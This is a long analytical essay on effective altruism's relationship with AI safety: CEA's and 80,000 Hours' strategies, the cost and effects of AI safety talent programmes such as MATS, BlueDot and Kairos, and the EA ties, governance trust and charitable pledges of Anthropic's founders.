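Under its principles-first approach, CEA has still given some causes more time than others. At its EA Global conferences in 2023, a third of the content on the three main stages covered questions common to all causes. Of the rest, 64% covered existential risk (about 43% of all main-stage content), 21% global health and development, and 15% animal welfare. CEA devoted its 2024 Bay Area conference to global catastrophic risks, partly because of its funder's priorities, but the 2025 event had no such theme. Robinson expected AI safety to keep getting more attention than any other cause.

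CEA partly relies on experienced people in the movement to judge which causes matter most, and Robinson worried that this could be circular. Organisers might cite a survey of movement leaders to justify a focus on existential risk, then use that focus to decide which leaders to invite next time. One commenter traced the bias further back to donors, because what CEA can raise money for affects who wants to work there, and its staff then choose which experts to trust. The commenter suggested that funders who want to recruit people to work on existential risk should say so rather than describe the work as general EA.

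In 2025 CEA set out to make the whole movement grow again. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Stewardship*, its strategy for 2025 and 2026, accepts that this might cause friction with others in the community. Robinson and his chief of staff, Oscar Howie, in *Building sustainable momentum*, reported the first year's results in early 2026:

| Measure | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|
| People taking part, at each level of involvement | Up 20–25%, against a target of 7.5–10% |
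| Conferences | The largest EA Global so far; EA Summits up from three to nine |
| Core staff at year's end | 66, up from 42 |
| Operating costs | $21.8 million, up 7%, or 0.4% on a like-for-like basis |
| Target for growth in 2026 | 10–15% |

The rise in participation reversed a moderate decline in 2023 and 2024. Part of the rise in staff came from transfers, since 13 of the 38 people CEA hired came from Effective Ventures' operations team or from EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds that merged with CEA in July 2025. CEA also took on some careers work, with a four-day online course for people changing jobs and an opportunities board that would otherwise have closed.

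The two decisions are more compatible than they appear. 80,000 Hours said it was still following EA's principles and was glad that CEA would go on building the community. The two organisations disagree about how much to commit to a current best guess. If the case for prioritising AI turns out to be wrong, 80,000 Hours will have to rewrite years of out-of-date advice, while CEA will still have members who know about malaria and factory farming.

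### A separate movement for AI safety

Effective altruists were arguing about this before either decision. In *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, Tom Barnes (2023) suggested that the two should become more separate, with AI safety expanding among machine learning researchers and EA expanding into other causes and as a movement in its own right. He was very uncertain about this and wrote mainly to start a discussion.

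In the discussion of Barnes's post, a commenter quoted William MacAskill, who had gone further. His best guess was that AI safety was now big enough to have its own movement, separate from EA. AI safety had largely grown up inside EA and the rationalist community, unlike global health and animal welfare, which had organised movements before effective altruists took an interest in them. MacAskill feared that AI safety would end up "eating EA", which would be a major loss if AI progress slowed, if the problem stopped being neglected, or if the case for working on it proved wrong. He also described social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI.

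Separation might also help AI safety. One person at EA Global in London in 2023 hadn't known AI safety would be discussed there until someone suggested going. People worried about AI may never look for help in a movement they associate with charity. Another commenter said many AI safety people in EA were simply afraid of a near-term disaster and weren't particularly interested in comparing causes.

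The best argument against separating effective altruism and AI safety is that some of the most useful ideas come from people who know more than one cause. One participant in the discussion was writing about what AGI could mean for animals, and complained that AI safety researchers thought almost entirely about human interests. Separate movements would have fewer such conversations. *Why EA Community building* therefore argues for having both effective altruism and AI safety groups, and for collaboration between them, since each attracts talented people whom the other would miss.

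Much of the separation has since happened without anyone deciding on it. In October 2025 MacAskill described AI safety as a field with its own momentum and institutions, whose student groups were often displacing EA ones. But AI safety is still not independent of EA, because the same people and donors connect the two.

### What effective altruism might offer AI safety

Arden Koehler, 80,000 Hours' web programme director, doesn't think AI safety has outgrown effective altruism (EA). In a 2025 memo, written in a personal capacity, she argued that her team should keep teaching EA's ideas and encouraging readers to join the community, because this would help AI go well. 80,000 Hours took a different emphasis in its announcement, saying it would do less to build the EA community.

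Koehler argues that little is known about which work on AI helps, so people have to keep judging for themselves and change course when they are wrong. She thinks EA trains them to do that. AI also offers people a great deal of money and power, and a community that talks openly about morality can make it easier to resist both. New moral questions will come up too, such as whether AI systems should have rights. Koehler accepts that a movement designed for this might do better, but she sees no existing candidate and doubts that anyone could build one quickly.

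The sharpest reply came from a commenter who called EA's AI safety work a talent programme for Anthropic. If a community admires people for taking jobs at an AI company, its approval adds to the pull of money and status, which Koehler had hoped it would counteract. Someone who had worked on AI safety projects answered that effective altruists were also heavily overrepresented in the least glamorous ones. Both based their claims on personal experience.

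There is little evidence that effective altruists do better work on AI than others. MacAskill, who reports the same claim, says many of the examples are too sensitive to publish. He instead quotes Caleb Parikh's list of influential people who are at least close to EA, which includes well-known safety researchers such as Rohin Shah, Buck Shlegeris and Beth Barnes. But the list contains only people Parikh already considers influential, and it doesn't compare them with researchers from other backgrounds. It also leaves out most of the people who build AI models, who arguably have more influence over what happens.

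Others object that an organisation cannot keep asking how to do the most good once it has settled on AI. One critic wrote that 80,000 Hours was in effect "saying the analysis is done". Koehler replied that people and organisations have always had to aim at some intermediate goal in order to do good. This is true of any charity, but 80,000 Hours had been unusual in helping its readers compare such goals.

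### MacAskill's case for a wider role

Two years after proposing a separate movement for AI safety, MacAskill argued that effective altruism should make advanced AI a major part of its identity. The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025) calls for the movement to take on questions that AI safety organisations usually leave out. These include the welfare of AI systems, the use of AI to seize political power, mass persuasion and the governance of space.

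MacAskill thinks EA should neither fade away now that it has pointed people to AI nor return to poverty and animals. He suggests that 30% or more of what EA courses teach should concern causes outside AI safety, pandemics, animal welfare and global health. He also suggests that about 15% of people in the movement should work mainly on such causes for now, rising to 30% or more. He supports CEA's principles-first approach, but worries that it can become a cover for keeping the same causes as before. He argues that if the world has changed, the same principles should lead to different priorities.

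He also questions CEA's emphasis on growth. In a footnote he sketches the movement as an economy that turns money and labour into good:

V = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

V is the good done, K is money, L is labour, and A stands for the movement's culture, institutions and knowledge. The exponent α, which MacAskill puts below a half, is the weight of money relative to labour. An improvement in A makes every dollar and every hour more useful, so it is worth more when the movement has more of both. MacAskill expects billions of dollars in new donations from people whose AI company shares have risen in value, and concludes that culture now matters more than recruitment. But in the same formula, each extra recruit is also worth more if money grows faster than the workforce. MacAskill admits that labour is scarcer than money for now, which favours CEA's plan.

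A commenter named Nick answered that a movement can do a lot of good without new ideas. He pointed out that GiveWell had raised $310 million in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy, and that an 80,000 Hours video about AI had reached seven million views. MacAskill replied that the question was whether the movement was doing the most good, and that the right priorities were unlikely to stay the same through decades of very rapid change. His own main caution is that few organisations yet work on the causes he favours, so most people he persuades will have to do something else first.

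### Whether AI drives out other causes

Some people who work on poverty have felt less welcome. One participant in the 2023 discussion had met global health people at EA conferences who were no longer sure they belonged there. They can leave easily and have more places to go than people worried about AI, because effective altruists provide so little of the money in global health. The participant put EA spending on global health and development at $400 million in 2021, against nearly $70 billion in worldwide aid for health, or about 0.6%.

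Another commenter thought people were switching to AI because the jobs and grants were there, not because the arguments had persuaded them. This would make the trend reinforce itself, since newcomers would see a movement full of AI researchers and conclude that it was no longer for people like them.

The organisers of an EA Global conference in Boston told one prospective attendee that about 10% of participants would focus on global health and development. They aimed to devote about 15% of the content to it. He estimated that this meant perhaps 100 to 150 people, which was enough for him to apply, though half as many might not have been. One estimate for one event can't show whether the share was rising or falling.

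CEA's later figures are some evidence against a general exodus, but they don't divide attendance by cause. Participation could have risen by a fifth while people who work on poverty kept leaving. The donation figures are more reassuring. The Animal Welfare Fund, which is part of EA Funds, raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. At EA conferences that year, 151 people took the 10% Pledge and 205 took a trial version. CEA calculates that this was a 76% increase on 2024, counting each trial pledge as a tenth of a full one. But the pledge covers gifts to any effective charity, and someone can give to malaria charities without feeling that they belong at an EA conference.

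AI has clearly taken attention away from other causes, both on CEA's main stages and in 80,000 Hours' new work. It is still unclear whether AI has also driven people out. CEA could help answer this by publishing how many attendees work on each cause and how many come back.

### People who call themselves "EA adjacent"

After FTX collapsed in November 2022, some people who had happily called themselves effective altruists began to say they were "EA adjacent". An essay on the EA Forum cited remarks by two people at Anthropic as examples of a habit its author thought was much more widespread. The author did not object to people dropping the label or making the case for AI safety without it, but thought it was a mistake to be evasive when someone asked directly.

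People who keep their distance from effective altruism avoid association with a notorious fraud and can work more easily with those who distrust the movement. One commenter on the essay noted that more effective altruists were now close to political power, where they had tactical reasons not to say what they thought. The Defense Department's slogan against effective altruism suggests that this caution had some basis. CEA encountered the same fear when hiring. One candidate had been reluctant to apply for any job that would put EA on her CV, until she read a CEA staff member's April Fools' post making fun of "EA adjacency".

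Some people have better reasons for saying they are not effective altruists, and are not hiding anything by saying so. Another commenter stopped identifying with EA before FTX failed, after feeling betrayed by how its leaders responded to a complaint. They compared the label to "Christian" in a country where people have only heard of Mormons, where it may be accurate but still give the wrong impression. Staff at AI companies may also disagree with many effective altruists about whether anyone should be trying to build AGI.

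Critics inside EA think being evasive about ties to the movement fails even as a tactic. Anyone who asks probably already knows something about the person's past, so a vague answer looks like a cover-up. The forum essay also describes a free-rider problem, in which each person who drops the label may benefit but those who keep it become easier to attack. MacAskill wants experienced people to be open about their connection to EA and write about its ideas in public. He thinks the movement will be controversial whatever it does, and that worrying about its brand has mainly made its public debate duller. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda did much as MacAskill asks when he wrote, in *Neel Nanda's quick takes*, that he still identified as an effective altruist and was not "EA adjacent".

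The public may mind less than these people fear. Research by Rethink Priorities in early 2025, which Robinson and Howie cite, suggested that people who had heard of EA mostly viewed it favourably, much as they had a year before. But this may not help someone whose career depends on a few hostile officials. CEA also admits that its efforts to improve EA's reputation outside the movement have not yet produced results.

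80,000 Hours' announcement is a mild example of how organisations adjust their language for different audiences. On the EA Forum, 80,000 Hours said it still used "EA values" to set priorities and recommended "EA-style thinking". On its own website, it changed these phrases to "our core values" and "some of the more niche ideas we've explored". Visitors to a careers site may not know what EA is, and 80,000 Hours does say there that the principles of effective altruism deeply informed those values.

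## Student groups and training programmes, and the choice between recruiting and research

A student worried about AI can now go from a first discussion group to a research job without joining effective altruism. The older route starts in a university EA group, while the newer one runs through AI safety student groups, online courses from the non-profit BlueDot Impact, and research programmes such as MATS. Some of the people who run these programmes could be doing research themselves, so the field gives up some research now in the hope of getting more later.

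### From an EA group to a safety job

An EA student group usually runs an introductory course of readings and discussions, along with socials and retreats. A member who becomes interested in AI might then get advice from 80,000 Hours and apply for a research fellowship, as some once did with FHI's Research Scholars Programme.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supports students who run university groups. According to *University Group Accelerator Program*, CEA's programme of that name has helped over 200 organisers, mostly to start or revive a group. CEA has since merged it into another programme, which gives organisers a mentor for between three weeks and a semester. In *Uni Groups Team's Quick takes*, CEA's Uni Groups Team announced that it would pause its winter retreat and summer internship to concentrate on mentoring.

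A count of organisers doesn't show how many members went on to work in AI safety. Even if few did, the groups wouldn't necessarily have failed, because a member who goes into malaria research is also a success by CEA's standards.

Recruitment through AI safety groups and courses began within EA organisations. Dewi Erwan was executive director of Effective Altruism Cambridge before he co-founded BlueDot, according to Hear This Idea's *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (2022). CEA's groups team also incubated support for AI safety groups and then spun it out, according to its 2023/24 review, *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team been Up to?* The mentoring programme for the groups' organisers moved to Kairos, a non-profit founded in mid-2024. Open Philanthropy later stopped funding student groups directly and handed that role to Kairos for most AI safety groups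 and to CEA for EA groups. An AI safety group can recruit students who have no interest in EA, even though the organisation and the donor supporting it may both have roots in EA.

### Groups, courses and research programmes

Kairos gives organisers of AI safety groups funding and mentoring, which they use to run activities that prepare members for careers in the field, according to its *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*. The number of groups grew from a few dozen to nearly 100, according to a Kairos job advertisement on the EA Forum.

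Students who want to try research can apply to SPAR, a part-time remote programme that Kairos also runs. In autumn 2025 it had 309 participants working on 80 projects with experienced researchers, according to Kairos's profile on a jobs site. SPAR received 6,000 applications for a later round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos (2026) expected to accept well over 500 people.

BlueDot's courses take 25 to 40 hours. Participants read for two or three hours, then spend two hours discussing the material online in groups of about eight with a facilitator. Most courses last five intensive days or five weeks, according to BlueDot. BlueDot trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, according to its own history. BlueDot's *AGI Strategy* gives a total of 12,000.

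MATS is smaller and far more intensive. Most fellows spend about 12 weeks on their own research project, with a mentor from the field and a research manager. They write a research plan early on and later present a poster at a symposium, according to MATS's guide for applicants. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in summer 2026. MATS used AI models to screen and score the applications before mentors ranked their preferred candidates (MATS 2026). According to its announcement, MATS moved to three cohorts a year that autumn.

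| Programme | People | Cost | Jobs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos's student groups and SPAR | Over 100 group organisers a semester; over 500 research places a round | About $14,000 per group ($1.4 million in grants, nearly 100 groups) | About 80 people in full-time safety jobs, by Kairos's count |
| BlueDot's courses | 12,000 trained | Free to participants; $71 million raised in all, according to BlueDot | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months, by BlueDot's count |
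| MATS | 446 fellows in four years | $27,000 per fellow for stipend and computing, plus housing, meals and travel | About 80% in AI safety or security and 10% founders of organisations, by MATS's count |

The programmes produced all the figures in the last column themselves, and they measured different things. Kairos had an AI agent search for former participants with safety jobs, and its staff then checked each one. It counted only jobs at organisations it considered committed to the mission, so its figure may be low. BlueDot does not define "impactful role". MATS also surveyed its alumni in 2025 and got 123 responses, but it warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply and treats the results as an upper limit.

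BlueDot's founders ran an alignment course in 2022, while they still worked at the Cambridge EA group. It took 342 people at a cost of £440 each. By early 2024, 123 of them were working roughly full-time on AI safety, up from 18 at the start. BlueDot's staff judged that about 20 of the 105 newcomers would not have been doing so without the course. That works out at about £7,500 per extra person, and even if the true number was only 10, the cost of about £15,000 each would still be cheap.

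### Whether they would have got there anyway

Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist with no stake in the programmes, audited 17 of them in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* None had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who did not take part. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one published its full cost per outcome.

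Thomas-Walters points out that a programme adds someone to the field only if that person would not have got there anyway and nobody equally good would have filled the job. Some programmes ask participants whether they would have got there anyway, but none had published anything on whether someone equally good would have filled their jobs. In MATS's survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and Thomas-Walters suspects that people this determined would often have found another way into the field.

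Her remedy is to compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. Organisers already have the application scores, and anyone can look up on LinkedIn who works in AI safety 18 months later. Most cohorts are too small to study alone, so she suggests pooling several programmes.

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that its main goal is to get strong people into the field faster, and that it doesn't claim to be the only reason they find jobs. In an earlier survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Kidd also argued against a commenter's proposal to allocate places at random, saying that mentors are volunteers who want the best applicants and that AGI may be only a few years away. That is a reasonable objection to a lottery, but Thomas-Walters's own design uses past records and would not change who gets in.

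Someone who had worked with ML4Good, another training programme, had a better objection. They said that ML4Good runs its courses mostly for the best three of about 15 participants, and that a study of borderline applicants would miss them. Thomas-Walters answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Nobody has the data to say which effect is larger. In response to the audit, ML4Good published its own impact assessment, including a response rate and full costs, and said it would aim to add a comparison group.

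Donors may know more than the public does. Kidd says Coefficient Giving has done several detailed investigations of MATS but published none of them. In 2026, Coefficient also gave Kairos $50 million for two years. Kairos calls the review behind its figure of 80 jobs "shallow", but says it also uses other methods to judge its effect.

### A year of research against a year of organising

Suppose an able graduate can spend the next year either doing safety research or running a student group, and will do research afterwards in both cases. One unit is the good she would do in a year of research. The numbers in this example are invented.

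Her group has 40 participants. Four of them (10%) enter the field, and a quarter of those, one person, would not have entered otherwise. This recruit is half as productive as she is and needs two years from the start of the organising year to become useful. Advanced AI arrives in six years, after which more safety research makes no difference, so the recruit does four years of useful work, worth two units.

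The recruit also needs supervision. A senior researcher who is two and a half times as productive as our graduate gives up one day a week for a year, which costs half a unit. The full sum is:

40 × 10% × 25% × (0.5 × (6 − 2) − 0.5) = 1.5

Organising therefore beats research by half a unit. But the lead is small, and each of these changes is enough on its own to reverse it:

| Change to one assumption | Value of organising (research = 1) |
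|---|---|
| 20 participants, not 40 | 0.75 |
| 5% enter the field, not 10% | 0.75 |
| 15% of entrants would not have entered anyway, not 25% | 0.9 |
| Recruit is 30% as productive as the organiser, not 50% | 0.7 |
| Recruit takes four years to become useful, not two | 0.5 |
| Supervision takes a day a week for three years, not one | 0.5 |
| Advanced AI arrives in four years, not six | 0.5 |

The share who would not have entered anyway is the hardest of these to know. Organising comes out ahead if that share is above about 17%. BlueDot estimated it at 20 out of 105 people, or 19%, for its 2022 course, which would put organising at 1.1. So even if we accept the organisers' own estimate, the two options are nearly equal in this example.

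The expected date of advanced AI matters because a year of research contributes immediately, while a recruit's work comes later. With everything else in the example unchanged, organising is the better choice only if advanced AI is more than five years away. Kairos used to worry about this delay. It thought its best participants would take one to three years to have an impact, but now estimates five to nine months. If recruits join halfway through the organising year, the new estimate would cut the delay in the example to about a year. Organising and research would then be equally valuable if advanced AI were four years away.

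Kairos's estimate covers only its most promising people, roughly the top tenth in SPAR and the top 30% of its group organisers. Kairos attributes the change mainly to urgency. More people are taking risks such as dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs, and the delay could lengthen again if the urgency fades.

Results may also vary widely around the average. A recruit twice as productive as the organiser would bring the total to 7.5 units, while many groups would add nobody. An organiser who thinks a few people do most of the good should worry less about attendance and more about whether those few would have come anyway.

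The example leaves out the people who would take the graduate's place. If another applicant could do her research job almost as well, her year of research adds much less than one unit. The same is true of her recruit's future job. The choice between recruiting and research therefore depends heavily on which posts would otherwise stay empty.

### What the field is short of

Plenty of junior researchers seem to want to enter AI safety. MATS had about 18 applicants for each place in summer 2026, and SPAR had up to 12. Kairos and Constellation, a Bay Area organisation that gives AI safety researchers workspace, expected research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. BlueDot's *Startup studio* put the number of people working full-time on AI safety at about 2,000, and Erwan put it at 2,000 to 3,000 in an October 2026 podcast listed on BlueDot's blog. These estimates are rough, and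 some people attend several fellowships, but the programmes may be training almost as many people in a year as the whole field employs.

Applications are a poor measure of ability. Kairos says that many of the new ones are weaker, but that the number of strong ones has risen.

The shortage is clearer among people who can supervise. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described many talented juniors and too few senior people to guide them. Since each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, organisations look for recruits who need almost no help. Some larger employers had the capacity to grow but could not get approval for more posts. Teichman presents his findings as impressions from interviews, and he spoke to few people who worked on governance.

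MATS had about 100 mentors for its 120 fellows in summer 2026, so it could hardly double in size without finding many more mentors. Kidd says that strong mentors seem much rarer than strong fellows. The supervision time in the worked example is therefore important, because a student group that sends more juniors to the same few mentors may be using up what the field has least of.

AI is also changing which juniors are useful. The organisations Teichman interviewed expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. Experienced engineers get more out of AI coding tools because they notice badly designed code, while juniors often accept it. If a recruit needs three years to reach that level, the job may have changed by then.

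Kairos and Constellation think the greatest shortage is of "generalists", such as programme managers, chiefs of staff and people who can run organisations. They say that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies may attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five from suitable people. They drew on conversations with about 30 senior people in the field and have not published the hiring data. They counted about seven fellowships for these roles, with around 300 places a year, and were launching an eighth, so they had an interest in the conclusion.

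This evidence weakens the case for a student group whose members nearly all want to be junior researchers, but strengthens it for a group that finds future managers or brings in experienced engineers, who could help supervise them. Running a group is also practice for the posts that are hardest to fill. A graduate who would otherwise compete with 17 others for one research place may well do more good by running a group for a year.

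A senior researcher should usually stay in research. In the worked example, a year of her own research is worth 2.5 units, compared with 1.5 for a year of organising, and she is also one of the few people who can train others. In October 2026 BlueDot's Chris Strahle published a post titled "If you are awesome at technical work, do talent". This advice seems better suited to a gifted graduate than to someone who could already lead a research team.

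### Objections to campus recruiting

Critics worry that organisers count recruits because sound judgement is hard to measure. BlueDot wants 100,000 people working on AI safety by 2030, about fifty times as many as it estimated were doing so when it set the goal. Kairos describes growth as the one bet its new plans share. An organiser with a growth target could easily prefer ten people who accept the usual plan to one person who finds a mistake in it. AI safety groups are also less likely than EA groups to ask members to compare AI with other problems, so students may get less practice at questioning whether AI should be the priority.

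BlueDot advises newcomers to start with a problem they want to solve rather than with the jobs on offer. Teichman's interviewees also cared about more than the number of recruits. They valued "research taste", the ability to recognise a promising question and plan work on it without constant guidance, and he suggests that mentors assess it in a standard report on each fellow. Kidd says MATS chooses the strongest applicants it can find. These replies are more convincing for MATS, where a mentor watches someone work for three months, than for a 25-hour course.

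Another worry is that students feel pressure to agree. Teichman found that employers rely above all on a recommendation from someone they trust. Twenty-one people in MATS's 2025 survey listed a mentor's reference among the ways the programme had helped them. A student who needs a reference has a reason not to argue too hard with the person who will write it. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but it would resemble the social pressure that MacAskill described among effective altruists.

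Kairos is also building Talent Commons, a database for organisations to share information about applicants and participants. It could help capable students without connections get noticed, but it could also spread one organiser's poor opinion of someone to many employers. Kairos says people will always be able to see everything on their profile, add to it or leave the system.

The pressure to hold particular views about AI risk probably differs by job. For its main research track in 2026, MATS gave half the marks for research skills, 35% for technical ability and 15% for soft skills. None of these requires a particular belief about AI risk, although applicants also had to describe their motivation. Kairos and Constellation, by contrast, list "strong mission alignment" among the core requirements for generalist posts. They argue that generalists need to understand the field well enough to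 spot opportunities an outsider would miss. That is a fair reason to want knowledge of AI safety, but an employer can mistake an applicant's disagreement for a lack of knowledge.

BlueDot tells undecided students that its main course will help them choose a direction, and it mentions technical research, governance, biosecurity and building something new as options. Someone who concludes that AI is less dangerous than the course suggests would have to look elsewhere for guidance. Students who leave university because they expect advanced AI within a few years have the most at stake. Kairos treats such moves as a sign that early support now produces results quickly, but if the forecast is wrong, most of the harm falls on the student.

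Some critics object that these programmes supply talent to the companies building the most advanced AI. BlueDot advertises that its alumni work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and MATS takes mentors from both companies and from OpenAI. In its 2024 alumni study, MATS listed three people who said they worked on AI capabilities. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, though one of them also worked on alignment. The true number may be higher, because the count includes only people who answered the survey and described their work that way.

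The 2025 survey does not reliably show how many alumni went to such companies. MATS's table gives shares between 50% and 100% for each cohort, and equally high shares for AI safety organisations, so the categories must overlap. But the commentary below the table gives lower figures for safety organisations than the table does. It would be more useful to know which team each person joined than which company.

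The organisers' best reply, given in Teichman's report, is that someone has to build safety measures into the systems people use without making those systems worse at other tasks. Teichman says this work cannot be studied outside the leading companies. A programme that kept its alumni away from those companies would leave the work to people with less training in safety. Critics can answer that the same engineer also helps the company sell a better product. Kidd concedes that such effects are hard to judge, and notes that people in the field still seriously disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the field's best-known inventions, has been good or bad for safety.

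## Anthropic's founders, its staff and their giving

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was founded in 2021 by seven former OpenAI employees: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. On 19 November 2026 the company listed its shares on Nasdaq at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, and about half the staff take part in a scheme in which the company adds to their donations. Much of this money could go to EA charities and AI safety groups, some of which have to judge whether Anthropic is behaving responsibly.

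### Signers, staff and investors

Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to join Giving What We Can, according to *Anthropic kurucuları hisselerinin yüzde 80'ini ayırdı!*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Takvim. In 2010 he wrote a guest post about his donations for GiveWell's blog, and Infobae reports that he gave $10,000 to VillageReach, a charity that improves access to vaccines. Tom Brown and Jack Clark have also signed Giving What We Can's 10% Pledge. Other signers include Amanda Askell, who wrote the principles for Claude's behaviour, and the safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Jacob Coxon, another signer, has left Anthropic and warned that superintelligent AI could escape human control.

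Madata's *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός*, a Greek news report, also mentions Avital Balwit, Dario Amodei's chief of staff. She was previously one of the five people who ran the FTX Future Fund, an EA funder.

The Wall Street Journal counted at least 50 current and former employees among the signers of the pledge. The Financial Times counted more than 60, according to the Swedish site Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. Anthropic had 5,300 employees when it listed, according to an Associated Press report on KSL. Even if all 60 signers still worked there, they would make up little more than 1% of the staff. Three of the seven founders have signed, so the pledge is much more common among the founders than among the staff as a whole.

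Both counts leave out people who agree with EA but have never signed anything. In early 2026 nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an EA conference in San Francisco. Transformer found that this was more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI laboratory combined.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, has the closest ties to both effective altruism and Anthropic. At Anthropic, he led development of the latest version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the dangers of its models.

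Some of Anthropic's first investors also came from this circle. Jaan Tallinn led the company's first funding round in 2021, Dustin Moskovitz invested early, and Sam Bankman-Fried's companies supplied most of the 2022 round. Technology companies later invested far more. By May 2024 Amazon had invested $4 billion and Google $2 billion, according to Observer's *The Case for Investing in Responsible A.I* (2024). Money from people close to EA therefore mattered most while the company was young and had little revenue.

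### What the Amodeis say about effective altruism

Dario and Daniela Amodei have both distanced themselves from effective altruism. Daniela told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term and had the impression it was somewhat outdated. Her best-documented tie to the movement is her marriage to Karnofsky, which shows that she knows its leaders well but not that she shares their philosophy.

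Ben Mann's case is much clearer, because in 2019 he published a blog post titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". The post is good evidence that he belonged to the movement then, though he may have changed his mind since. Transformer calls Mann a co-founder of Anthropic, but the company's prospectus lists only the seven people above as co-founders.

Dario Amodei's connection to effective altruism is harder to classify. When he signed the pledge, he said that giving away a significant part of his income was fundamental to his mission of making the world better. Kaplan remembers an earlier conversation, when the two were doctoral students sharing a car to an event, about "thoroughly investigating what kinds of charitable causes could do the most good". That is close to CEA's definition of effective altruism. Amodei later advised Open Philanthropy on AI.

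So he clearly sympathised with EA's central idea, and he acted on it with his own money when he had little. The pledge he signed in 2010 was about poverty in developing countries, so signing it isn't evidence of his views on AI. But the pledge is for life, and an EA organisation runs it. He can fairly say that he doesn't belong to the movement today, but it would be misleading to suggest that he had little to do with it.

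Both siblings have a reason to stress their distance from effective altruism, since US officials have used the movement's name to attack the company. Their past conduct therefore deserves more weight than how they describe themselves now, but having a motive doesn't show that either is insincere.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outsiders who choose some of Anthropic's directors. It holds a special class of shares, called Class T, and at first this let it elect one director out of five. That number was to rise to two and then three, a majority, as time passed or the company reached certain milestones, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic named five trustees in September 2023, all with some connection to EA organisations or their donors:

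| Trustee in 2023 | Post at the time | Connection to EA |
|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah, chair | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | Former managing director of GiveWell |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive, Evidence Action | Her charity received money on GiveWell's recommendation |
| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures' US charity | Ran an EA organisation |
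| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center | Former technical adviser to Open Philanthropy |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND, a research organisation | Founded a Georgetown University centre with Open Philanthropy's money |

Only Robinson was running an EA organisation when Anthropic announced the list. He stayed on the trust for a time after he became chief executive of CEA. Shah had worked for GiveWell. The other three had worked with EA donors or received their money, which is a weaker connection.

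Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024. The trustees appointed since then have come from other fields. Richard Fontaine, who joined in 2025, runs a national security think tank. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, joined in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Shah was still chair in October 2026, according to the Reuters report, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Of these four trustees, only Shah has worked for an EA organisation.

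The trust can now elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders control other shareholder votes because they jointly own a single share with 50.1% of the votes, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. The AI blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

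After OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman and then brought him back, investors and customers asked whether the same could happen at Anthropic. The company's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured them that it couldn't, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. OpenAI's employees had defeated their board by threatening to leave, and if thezvi is right, Anthropic's founders and employees could use their votes to overrule the trust.

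### The founders' promise

The founders' promise to give four-fifths to charity is worth about $113 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. According to the prospectus, the seven founders held about 1.7 billion shares between them on 30 September 2026, worth $141 billion at that price. Each founder would keep about $4 billion. By 27 November the share price had risen to $91.88, which raised the value of the promise to about $125 billion.

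This is much more than the 10% Pledge asks for. Three of the founders signed the pledge, and The Economist estimated a tenth of their income at about $6 billion. Daniela Amodei told Fortune (2026) that the founders believe philanthropy should be part of how the company runs.

The promise isn't legally binding, and the listing documents state that the founders can withdraw it. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that the founders can't sell most of their stock for 365 days after the listing. Their sales during that period therefore won't show whether they intend to keep the promise.

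### The Public Benefit Fund and the staff scheme

Anthropic announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund in October 2026 and committed 5% of its shares to it. That is nearly 850 million shares, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises reporting by the technology site TechCrunch. The fund can make large gifts to non-profits or pay particular groups of people directly. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has ruled out using its shares for lobbying or political donations.

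Anthropic owns all of the fund, which is a limited liability company rather than a charity. In October Anthropic had not said who would choose the recipients, who could apply or when the money would go out, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*. The board may add another 2% of Anthropic's shares each time the company's value rises by half, starting at $124.50 a share, but does not have to. This structure gives outsiders much less control than OpenAI's, under which a non-profit foundation owns 26% of the company and appoints its board.

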